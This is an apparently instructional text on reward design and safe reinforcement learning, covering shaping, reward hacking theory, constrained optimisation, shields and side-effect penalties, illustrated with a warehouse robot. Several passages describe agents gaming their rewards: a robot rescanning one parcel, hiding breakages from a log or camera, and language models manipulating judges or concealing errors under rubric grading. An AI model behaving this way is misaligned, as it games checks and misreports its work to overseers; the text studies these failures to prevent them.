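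In the warehouse, the designers could set the potential to −3 times the distance from the table. The robot starts at a potential of −9 and earns a bonus of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by going straight there. If it shuffles first, it loses 3 for each step away and regains 3 for each step back, so its bonus is still 9. The direct trip now earns 16 and a trip with one shuffle earns 14, the same gap of 2 as before the designers added the bonus.

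The proof in Klassen's slides also covers actions with uncertain results. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

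This is the original equation with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ in place of Q. So shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the best action unchanged. The same subtraction applies to the values of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus, unless it only rescales the whole reward, can change the best policy in some environment. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later showed that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The bonuses therefore act as a hint about where to look first, and a good potential approximates the value function. In the 1999 experiments, on a grid where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the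 potential was minus the number of steps left to the goal, estimated as the distance divided by 0.8.

The guarantee applies to the full return. If a planner looks only six steps ahead, the potential of the sixth state doesn't cancel, and it affects the choice of plan just as a learned value estimate would. Safe shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward, so plan C will still score highest and the robot will learn it faster.

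### Mistaking a means for an end

Potential-based shaping is safe because it subtracts the bonus for a promising state when the robot leaves that state. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show that a reward that keeps rewarding the agent for staying in a promising state can cause misalignment.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach a second state, the means, which has a reward of −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability, ε. From the means it can move on to the goal, which has a large reward, M, but it then returns immediately to the ordinary state.

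Suppose M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the ordinary state, then one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers then notice that the means leads to the goal and give the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's. Under this proxy, moving on earns (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5, so the planner stays there permanently. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get. With these numbers, any reward for the means above 0.99, just under 1 per cent of the goal's, has the same effect.

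This happens because the agent can't visit the goal often and can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only for what comes next. The warehouse robot is less prone to this problem because it can deliver a parcel every six steps. The risk is greater for the paper's hypothetical AI therapist, which treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder partly by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If its reward counts each success, it earns more by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would then stop coming.

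The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the authors expect real rewards to mix means and ends less neatly than their definition requires. They do cite a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward was high wherever progress seemed likely.

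### Where the scores come from

That agent's reward came from human judgements, one of the main alternatives to writing a formula by hand, and nobody told the agent to value ladders.

Anyone can read a handwritten reward, but its most common fault is leaving something out, as with the crates. It also works badly for tasks that people can recognise but not define, such as answering helpfully or driving considerately.

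For those tasks, engineers can show people pairs of short clips and ask which is better. The usual method fits a reward to the answers by assuming that people compare the total rewards earned within the clips, R₁ and R₂, and choose the first clip with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. But people also think about what will happen next. They prefer a clip of the robot lifting a parcel to one of it standing idle because they expect a delivery. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the clips show single steps that together connect all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function plus a constant. A planner trained on it is therefore rewarded for steps towards a goal as if they were goals themselves. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which still leads to the worst policy in the three-state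 example.

The value function is the ideal potential for shaping, as Klassen points out, but it can be a disastrous reward. Shaping rewards the agent only for increases in value and penalises decreases, whereas using the value function as the reward gives the agent the full value again at every step.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) shows that different rewards can fit human data equally well, however much is collected, so the data may not settle what people meant. Some differences between these rewards are harmless, such as those produced by potential-based shaping, but others matter when the agent uses the reward in a new environment. Combining different kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity.

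Language models add problems of their own. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward model reduces many people's views on truthfulness, tone and safety to one number. Training then favours features that raters reliably liked and that are easy to produce, such as length, agreement, neat formatting or an authoritative tone. Replacing the raters with an AI judge is cheaper, but the trained model then learns to match the judge's biases and exploit the errors it misses.

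Answers that only sound good are much less likely to pass automatic checks, such as unit tests and answer keys, but these checks measure very little. If a check covers only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a sound proof.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, which a model usually applies. It can cover more than a test can, and people can read and debate each item. But Wang and colleagues list rubric grading among the settings where models manipulate the judge, comply selectively or conceal errors. If a rubric for the warehouse robot included "the log records no breakages", the robot could break crates and still satisfy it by leaving the breakages out of the log.

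It makes sense to use an automatic check wherever one exists and save human judgement for the rest. The warehouse could count deliveries and broken crates automatically and ask people only whether the robot got in anyone's way. But if a planner finds one of these measures easier to game than the others, it will probably concentrate on that one.

### Checking a draft

Designers can find many mistakes in a reward before training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks and apply them to published rewards for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers and studied 10 in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. If a reward fails any of the first four checks, it has a problem, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

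| Check | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping. Of the 8 studied in detail, none separated it from the true reward. |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. |
| Does it accept a reasonable amount of risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk US teenager's. |
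| Can the agent learn a loophole? | No spectacular cases, but one car kept to the middle of a racetrack because its reward paid for this. |
| Is anything missing? | Passenger comfort is an easy thing to leave out. |
| Does it count anything twice? | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs would both count damage to the car. |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so. |
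| Is the description complete? | Only 1 of 10 papers fully described the reward, discounting, time step and stopping conditions. |

The risk check needs a short calculation. The designers take a bad outcome, a safe default and a good outcome, and find the probability p of success at which the reward makes a gamble on the first and last exactly as good as the default:

G(default) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

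Suppose staying parked scores 0, completing a 10-kilometre trip scores 10, and crashing halfway scores −90. Then p is 0.9, so driving scores better on average than staying parked even for a car that crashes on almost one trip in ten. At one crash in ten trips, the car drives nine full trips and one half trip per crash, or 95 kilometres. Under the most cautious reward in the survey, driving would still score better than staying parked at up to about 2,000 times the crash rate estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, so this standard doesn't fairly apply to it.

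Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach a beginner not to drive at all, which could be used to defend the lenient rewards. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves. Either way, the designers still write down the true penalty and treat any leniency as temporary help with learning.

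The same approach works for the crates. Plan B beats plan A by 20 points in the original reward and breaks five crates, so any penalty below 4 per crate leaves plan B ahead. If a designer added a penalty of 3 per crate, the planner would still choose plan B and break all five.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating driving rewards, and described some of these checks as impractical to do by hand. Nobody can work through every traffic situation to see whether a reward encourages bad driving. The review suggested using software that generates dangerous scenarios as a first step towards automating the work.

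### What happens when experts tune a reward

Most designers work by trial and error rather than from a checklist. They write a reward, train an agent, and adjust the numbers when they dislike the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 surveyed reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their latest reward this way.

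The researchers studied this practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of being hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, then again with 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Changing the learning algorithm usually had a similar effect. A reward may therefore work well only with the settings its designer used.

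They then gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field an hour to design a reward for the same world. Fifty-three per cent produced a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water. Almost everyone added shaping, though the available algorithms could learn without it. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

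The most common mistake was to grade each situation by how good it seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because a hungry agent earns 0.3 at every step there, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a run of −1s on the way back. The participant ranked the situations without accounting for how the agent adds up rewards over time, which only 30 per cent of participants mentioned.

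The study used one simple world, and most participants were students working quickly. A professional team would have more time, but usually a harder task with no exact score to compare against.

### When a proxy can be hacked

All these checks look for particular faults. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what it would mean for an imperfect reward to be safe to optimise in any direction. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy return of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected intended return. The two rewards are *hackable* if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

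J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

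The original warehouse reward is hackable, since it prefers plan B to plan A. Suppose the designers repair it by charging for broken crates and ignoring repeat scans. Plan C still earns 10 for its first scan, so the returns become:

| Plan | Repaired proxy | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | −70 | −70 |
| C | −10 | −20 |

Both columns now rank the plans A, C, B, so among these three the proxy is unhackable. But the robot could also choose at random, following plan A with probability 70 per cent and plan B with probability 30 per cent. This mixture averages −14 in both columns. Plan C scores higher than the mixture on the proxy (−10) but lower on intended value (−20), so the repaired reward is still hackable.

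Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If a pair of rewards is unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two in different proportions can achieve any return in between, so every other policy has the same return as one mixture on the proxy and one on the intended reward. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. With an unhackable proxy, every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, so the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does. The only exception is a useless reward that gives every policy the same score.

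A longer proof extends the result to policies that choose each action with fixed probabilities and have no memory. The result also holds if the designers consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible. Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, as the cleaning robot example shows. The authors conclude that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable when measured against everything people care about. They recommend that designers restrict the available policies, limit the optimisation or rely on something other than reward.

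The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a pair of policies even if no planner would move from one to the other. For example, it doesn't matter that the repaired warehouse reward misjudges a coin toss between plans A and B when plan A beats both. Even when hacking is possible, it may not occur. The paper cites experiments with deliberately flawed proxies in which it occurred in 5 of 9 settings.

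*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition of reward hacking, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. The definition relies on a base policy, a trusted way of behaving under which the proxy and the intended reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that scores highest on the proxy does worse on the intended reward than the base policy. In the robot example, a base policy that keeps to the safe route earns 10. The original reward leads to plan C, worth −20, so it results in reward hacking. The repaired reward leads back to plan A and avoids reward hacking as long as plan A remains the highest-scoring plan the robot can find.

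## Setting limits as constraints instead of penalties

The repaired warehouse reward subtracts 20 for each broken crate, which works because somebody knows what a crate is worth. Often nobody can assign a value to a harm, or the designers have to meet a limit that a regulator or customer has set. Any penalty they choose is then a guess and may be too low to change the robot's plan.

A constraint sets the limit directly. The designers measure the harm separately from the reward and give the planner a budget for it, which extra reward cannot increase. Suppose they lock the scanner in place, which rules out plan C, and go back to the original reward, which does not account for the crates.

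### A budget for broken crates

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with a limit for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the best policy π as the one that solves

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

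where J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. In the warehouse, the cost is 1 for each broken crate.

If the budget is zero, the robot has to choose plan A. Suppose instead that the designers allow one broken crate per shift on average. Plan B breaks five, so the robot can use it on one shift in five, and its average return rises from 10 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. The robot uses the whole budget because each broken crate adds 4 points to its return, and a planner will do the same whenever causing harm raises its return. The designers lose 20 on each broken crate, so the intended value falls from 10 to −6.

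No fixed penalty makes the robot use plan B on one shift in five. With a penalty of p per crate, plan B earns 30 − 5p and plan A earns 10, so the robot always chooses B when p is below 4 and always chooses A when p is above 4. At exactly 4, the two plans and every mixture of them earn the same, so using B on one shift in five is no better than any other split. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, it violated the safety limit heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

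Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove that sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. In their example, the designer wants to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. If the designer instead minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the penalty weight, the answer is π/2 when c is below 1 and 0 when c is above 1. No value of c gives a point in between.

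Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, a neural network must have at least half its parameters set to zero. Searching for the right penalty took seven training runs, while a constrained method can do the job in one. They also argue that constraints help with accountability, because lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning, while raising the budget from one crate to two is a visible decision that people can question.

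A penalty may be better than a constraint when a quantity is a preference that people are willing to trade against others. For example, the designers know what the crates are worth, and a penalty of 20 gives a better result than a budget of one.

### Learning the price

The most common way to train a planner under a constraint still uses a price, but the training process sets it. The method combines the return and the budget in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

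L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the amount each unit of cost subtracts from L. The method chooses the policy to maximise L and adjusts λ to minimise it. In the warehouse, with a budget of one crate, the highest L that any policy can reach is 18 when λ is 3, 14 when λ is 4 and 15 when λ is 5. The lowest of these, 14, equals the return of the best policy that keeps to the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that this equality holds for constrained decision processes in general, so with unlimited data the method converges to the best permitted policy.

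Each round of training has three steps. The agent acts for a while, and the designers' program records the average cost. The program then trains the policy on an adjusted reward, which is the reward minus λ times the cost. Finally, it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

The penalty weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The step size α sets how fast the weight changes.

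Suppose α is 0.6, the price starts at 0, and the robot always switches to the best plan at the current price. In the first round it chooses plan B and goes four crates over budget, so the price rises by 2.4. It chooses B again, and the price reaches 4.8. Plan A is now better, and each round without breakages lowers the price by 0.6, to 4.2 and then 3.6. At 3.6 plan B is better again, so the robot chooses it and the price rises to 6. From then on the robot repeats four rounds of A and one of B.

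The average over the cycle is one crate per round, as the designers asked. But if they stop training at the wrong moment, they will deploy a robot that uses plan B on every shift. A real neural network changes more gradually, so the swings are smaller but don't disappear. Achiam and colleagues found that this method often over- or under-corrected. In one run, the agent kept roughly to its limit for about 350 rounds, then learned to run and went well over the limit before the penalty weight had risen enough to stop it. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept simpler agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their return.

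Engineers can reduce these oscillations with methods from control theory, like those that keep a thermostat from overshooting. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that estimates disturbances to the quantity being limited and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulated tests. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer only when the update to the constraint's weight (the Lagrange multiplier) included enough damping.

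### Average, worst case or never

A robot that breaks five crates on one shift in five meets its budget on average, but the manager on duty that day may not find this reassuring. Designers can apply limits to other quantities, and the choice affects how often the robot may use plan B:

| Limit | Shifts with plan B | Return | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crate per shift on average | 1 in 5 | 14 | −6 |
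| At most a 5% chance of breaking more than one crate | 1 in 20 | 11 | 6 |
| One crate per shift on average over the worst fifth of shifts | 1 in 25 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| No broken crates at any time | Never | 10 | 10 |

The third row uses *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. If the robot uses plan B on one shift in five, it breaks five crates on each of the worst fifth of its shifts, so the measure is 5. To reduce the measure to 1, the robot can use plan B on only 4 shifts in 100. The worst 20 shifts then include those 4 and have 20 broken crates in total, an average of 1 per shift. *SAFER* (2026) points out that designers can easily add this measure to an agent that plans as it acts, because the agent's objective remains explicit while it chooses.

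A limit on the probability of a bad outcome doesn't account for how bad it is. A plan that broke 50 crates would count the same as plan B, so the robot could use it just as often. The worst-fifth measure would count it as ten times worse.

The strictest limit applies in every state. It is harder to enforce than it sounds, because a robot can be safe now and already certain to do harm. If it is moving at full speed one metre from a crate and needs two metres to stop, it has broken nothing yet but has no safe action left. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, deal with this by using a method from control theory called reachability. They give each state a margin ℓ, which is positive when the state is safe and negative during a violation, and define

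V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of γᵗℓ(s_t)]

V(s) is the smallest safety margin the agent will have if it behaves as safely as possible from state s onwards. If V is zero or more, some policy can stay safe indefinitely. If V is negative, every policy will eventually cause a violation, so the agent has to act while V is still positive.

None of these limits affects plan C. If the designers unlock the scanner, the robot can rescan one parcel for a return of 50 without breaking a crate. The plan therefore meets even the strictest limit in the table, and the penalty per broken crate falls to zero. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that separating the objective from safety prevents agents from exploiting the reward through harmful behaviour. This is true only of harms that the cost function measures. The designers could add a second constraint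 against moving the scanner, but only if they thought of it. Penalising harms that nobody has named requires a different approach.

### Enforcing the limit

Learning the penalty weight doesn't guarantee that the policies an agent uses during training stay within the limit. Achiam and colleagues developed *constrained policy optimisation* to improve on this. At each update, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current one and whose estimated cost is within the limit. It recalculates the penalty weight from scratch each time, so the weight doesn't lag behind changes in the policy. If the agent is so far over the limit that no nearby policy would meet it, the next update only reduces cost.

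They prove that if the current policy is one the algorithm could have chosen, the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of actions can change expected future cost in any one state. This is a weaker guarantee than it may appear. If γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so even an ε of a hundredth of a crate allows an overshoot of 14 crates. In the experiments the algorithm did far better than that and kept simple agents almost exactly at the limit. As an extra precaution, the researchers usually counted the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state as part of the cost.

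A *shield* checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks or replaces any that would break the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields alongside action masks, which remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, and recovery policies, which take over in dangerous states. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a shield that predicts the cost of the proposed action and substitutes the nearest action whose predicted cost is acceptable. If the warehouse robot proposes to drive at 2 metres per second and the shield predicts a collision at any speed above 1.2, the robot drives at 1.2.

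A shield has the advantage of not relying on the policy having learned to be safe. *VLSA* (2025) presents a run-time safety layer for robots for this reason, arguing that training alone usually treats safety as a soft objective and leaves behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. A shield can guarantee that the agent stays within the limit if the shield's predictions are right and a safe action is always available. Its designer therefore needs to know which states are dangerous, which is much easier for a robot moving among crates than for an agent sending emails.

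Planners can also apply the limit while they compare plans. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a world model that predicts cost as well as reward. The planner draws many action sequences, some at random and some from a policy trained only on reward, and runs each through the model. If enough of them have a predicted cost below the limit, it ranks only those by predicted reward. Otherwise, it ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. It then draws new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats this process several times, and carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final set.

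Several versions of the method were tested on simulated robots that had to reach a target or push a box while avoiding obstacles. One version, which used the world model to train a policy in advance, earned about as much reward as an earlier method called LAMBDA, with 94.3 per cent less safety cost across five camera-based tasks. Planning while acting earned more reward when obstacles moved, but often failed to find a technique for pushing the box that the trained policy found. These benchmarks are older and simple, but the results show that a planner can get close to zero cost while still performing its task.

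Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building limits into the planner more permanently. Huang and colleagues summarise his 2022 design as a world model combined with costs that reflect the agent's discomfort. The designers fix some of these costs by hand, and the planner searches for actions that it predicts will keep them low. LeCun has since called the fixed safety terms *guardrail objectives*.

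Fixing the terms prevents one kind of drift, since further learning can't change them. But a fixed cost function still takes the planner's learned description of the world as input. If that description changes, or leaves out the crates, the same function will measure something else. The planner also has to reject every plan that exceeds a guardrail. If it adds the guardrail costs to its other objectives instead, they become penalties again, and a large enough reward can outweigh them.

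### Robots and language models

Much recent work on constraints concerns *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. SafeVLA trains these models with a learned penalty weight on average safety violations. Tayal and Nambi argue that a single weight makes the robot too cautious where it is safe and not cautious enough where it isn't. In their method, ShieldVLA, a second network estimates whether the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards only progress on the task when it can, and only a return to safety when it may not be able to. ShieldVLA does not run a shield after training.

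They compared the methods in five simulated settings, counting an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation. These are the results for three of them:

| Setting | Measure | No constraint | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot indoors | Success | 30% | 34% | 54% |
| | Average cost | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Household robot finding its way | Success | 45% | 59% | 68% |
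| | Average cost | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | Success | 10% | 34% | 45% |
| | Average cost | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.5 |

Both constrained methods reduced cost and increased success, partly because the success measure counts any episode with a collision as a failure. Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA reduced cost by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA, although averaging the reductions in their five settings gives about 47 per cent. Even ShieldVLA failed in roughly a third to two-thirds of episodes, depending on the setting, so none of these robots would be ready for a busy warehouse.

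A further test on the wheeled robot kept ShieldVLA's safety network but used it to set an ordinary penalty in every state. Average cost was 7.8, close to ShieldVLA's 6.9 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but the success rate was only 33 per cent. Better information about danger seems to explain most of the reduction in cost, while switching between the two kinds of training seems to explain most of the extra success.

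The best-known constrained method for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. People judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of the model's answers separately. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns a harm score from the harmfulness judgements. Training adjusts the weight on the harm score to keep its average below a threshold. With a single combined score, a very helpful answer could make up for being somewhat harmful. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a language model trained with a fixed penalty may give a few unsafe answers in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even if it should never give any.

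A limit on average cost can miss rare harm. If one conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous request, and each harmful answer has a cost of 1, a model that always complies and is otherwise harmless has an average cost of only 0.001. If the limit applies instead to the average over the worst thousandth of conversations, the same model has a cost of 1. Agents that use tools can also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent, so designers need to calculate their cost from the whole sequence of actions.

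### How limits fail

An agent that learns about danger only from experience has to do some damage first. In the training loop above, the robot broke ten crates before the price passed 4. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test in which an agent had to cross an island without touching the water and received its distance from the water at every step. Two standard learning algorithms solved the task, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a way to use the distance information, so both ignored it.

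Wendl and colleagues avoid most of this damage with the SOOPER algorithm, which starts with a cautious policy that the designers already trust. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then handing control to the trusted policy. If the total would reach the budget, the trusted policy takes over. With a budget of one crate, the warehouse robot could enter the short cut while the estimate was 0.3, but would have to hand over control before the estimate reached 1.

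The agent also trains inside its world model, where an imagined run ends whenever the trusted policy would take over. When that happens, the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would go on to collect. It therefore learns to stay in control only where it can do better than the trusted policy without exceeding the cost limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward, averaged over five repetitions, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

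The proof that SOOPER stays within its budget assumes that the trusted policy is safe in every environment the designers consider plausible, that the environment responds smoothly to the agent's actions, and that the world model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The limit also still applies to expected cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes another way to reduce real damage, by training a robot on video generated by a world model and predicting the risk of collision from the model's internal state.

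Any method that predicts cost can fail when the prediction is wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot whose internal state no longer includes an obstacle it can't currently see. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and a short delay in carrying out the command leaves too little time to stop.

A constraint can even concentrate such errors. Suppose the warehouse robot considers 100 versions of the short cut, each of which would break five crates, and its world model wrongly predicts no breakages for two of them. The limit removes the other 98. The remaining two each have a predicted return of 30, against 10 for plan A, so the robot chooses one of them and breaks five crates, even though its model was wrong about only 2 per cent of the short cuts.

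Planners vary in how strongly they exploit errors in their world models. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner it compared overestimated its return, by about 2.1 points when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 points when planning 30 steps ahead. But this appeared to come from how the value function was fitted, and there was no evidence that combining gradient-based search with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

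A constraint can also fail when conditions change. When Tayal and Nambi changed the lighting for the wheeled robot, SafeVLA's average cost rose from 14.6 to 22.7, about the same as the unconstrained robot's cost in normal light. The weight SafeVLA gave to the cost had suited the training conditions and could not adjust afterwards. ShieldVLA's cost stayed low under new lighting, at 5.7, but rose to 10.7 when they changed the colours too.

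Finally, the cost measure is itself a proxy. ShieldVLA learns its costs from a vision-language model that scores each camera image on factors such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and the robot's room to manoeuvre. Replacing these scores with a simple record of collisions cut the wheeled robot's average cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but it also cut the success rate from 54 to 31 per cent because the robot became cautious too early. Smaller scoring models failed on rare images, which is a problem because dangerous situations are often rare.

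A limit on measured harm also pushes a planner towards plans whose harm the measure misses. Suppose a crate counts as broken only if the robot's forward-facing camera records the damage. A robot that reverses through the short cut and breaks five crates then has a measured cost of zero and a return of 30, so even a budget of zero will not rule out this plan.

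## Penalising side effects and the gathering of power

Designers can set a budget for broken crates only if they think of the crates, and the robot can also damage the warehouse's doors, cables, shelves and floor in ways that nobody has listed. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) connect this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty in AI in which every action has many effects and designers cannot penalise each bad one. Turner and his colleagues want designers to specify only what the agent should do, while a general penalty discourages needless damage.

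One way to build such a penalty is to deduct points when the planner makes something impossible that was possible before. Suppose the designers use the stock database to generate a list of abilities, where each ability is being able to ship a particular item intact. They don't need to know which items are fragile or where they stand. The robot loses p points for each ability it destroys. With the scanner locked in place, plan A wins whenever p is above 4. That is the same threshold as for a penalty on each broken crate, even though nobody wrote a rule about breakages.

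Like the crate budget, this penalty does not affect plan C if the scanner is loose, because a robot that spends its shift rescanning one parcel can still ship every crate afterwards.

### What to compare with

To charge for a change, the designers have to decide what the world should be compared with (the *baseline*) and how to measure the difference (the *deviation*). Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the planner's total reward at each step as

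r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_t+1; s′_t+1)

where s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is the strength of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a strict limit because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. Saving a few seconds should not outweigh the penalty for a broken vase.

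The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalises the agent for changes that other people make. Suppose p is 5 and workers load four crates onto a lorry during the shift. The robot can no longer ship those crates, so it loses 20 points and plan A earns −10. If it spends 6 steps pushing a pallet against the loading door and then makes two deliveries, it earns 20 − 20 = 0 and keeps all its abilities. The penalty gives the robot a reason to stop the workers doing their jobs. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

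**Doing nothing from the start.** The designers can instead compare the world with a simulation in which the robot stood idle all shift. The workers load the lorry in both versions, so the robot is not penalised for it. But this baseline can make an agent undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. They describe an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. In the idle simulation the vase breaks, so the agent is penalised at every step for which the vase stays whole. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

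The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt is penalised for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put the vase back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent isn't penalised. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing for many steps, both from the state after the action and from the state after one step of inaction, and compare the results.

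Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the controls at almost any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car changes nothing, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that the agent may do something worse and take its hands off the wheel, because that is the action with no penalty.

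### How to measure the difference

An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is then 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). But once the robot has broken one crate, it can never return to the baseline, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred more does not increase it.

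*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach:

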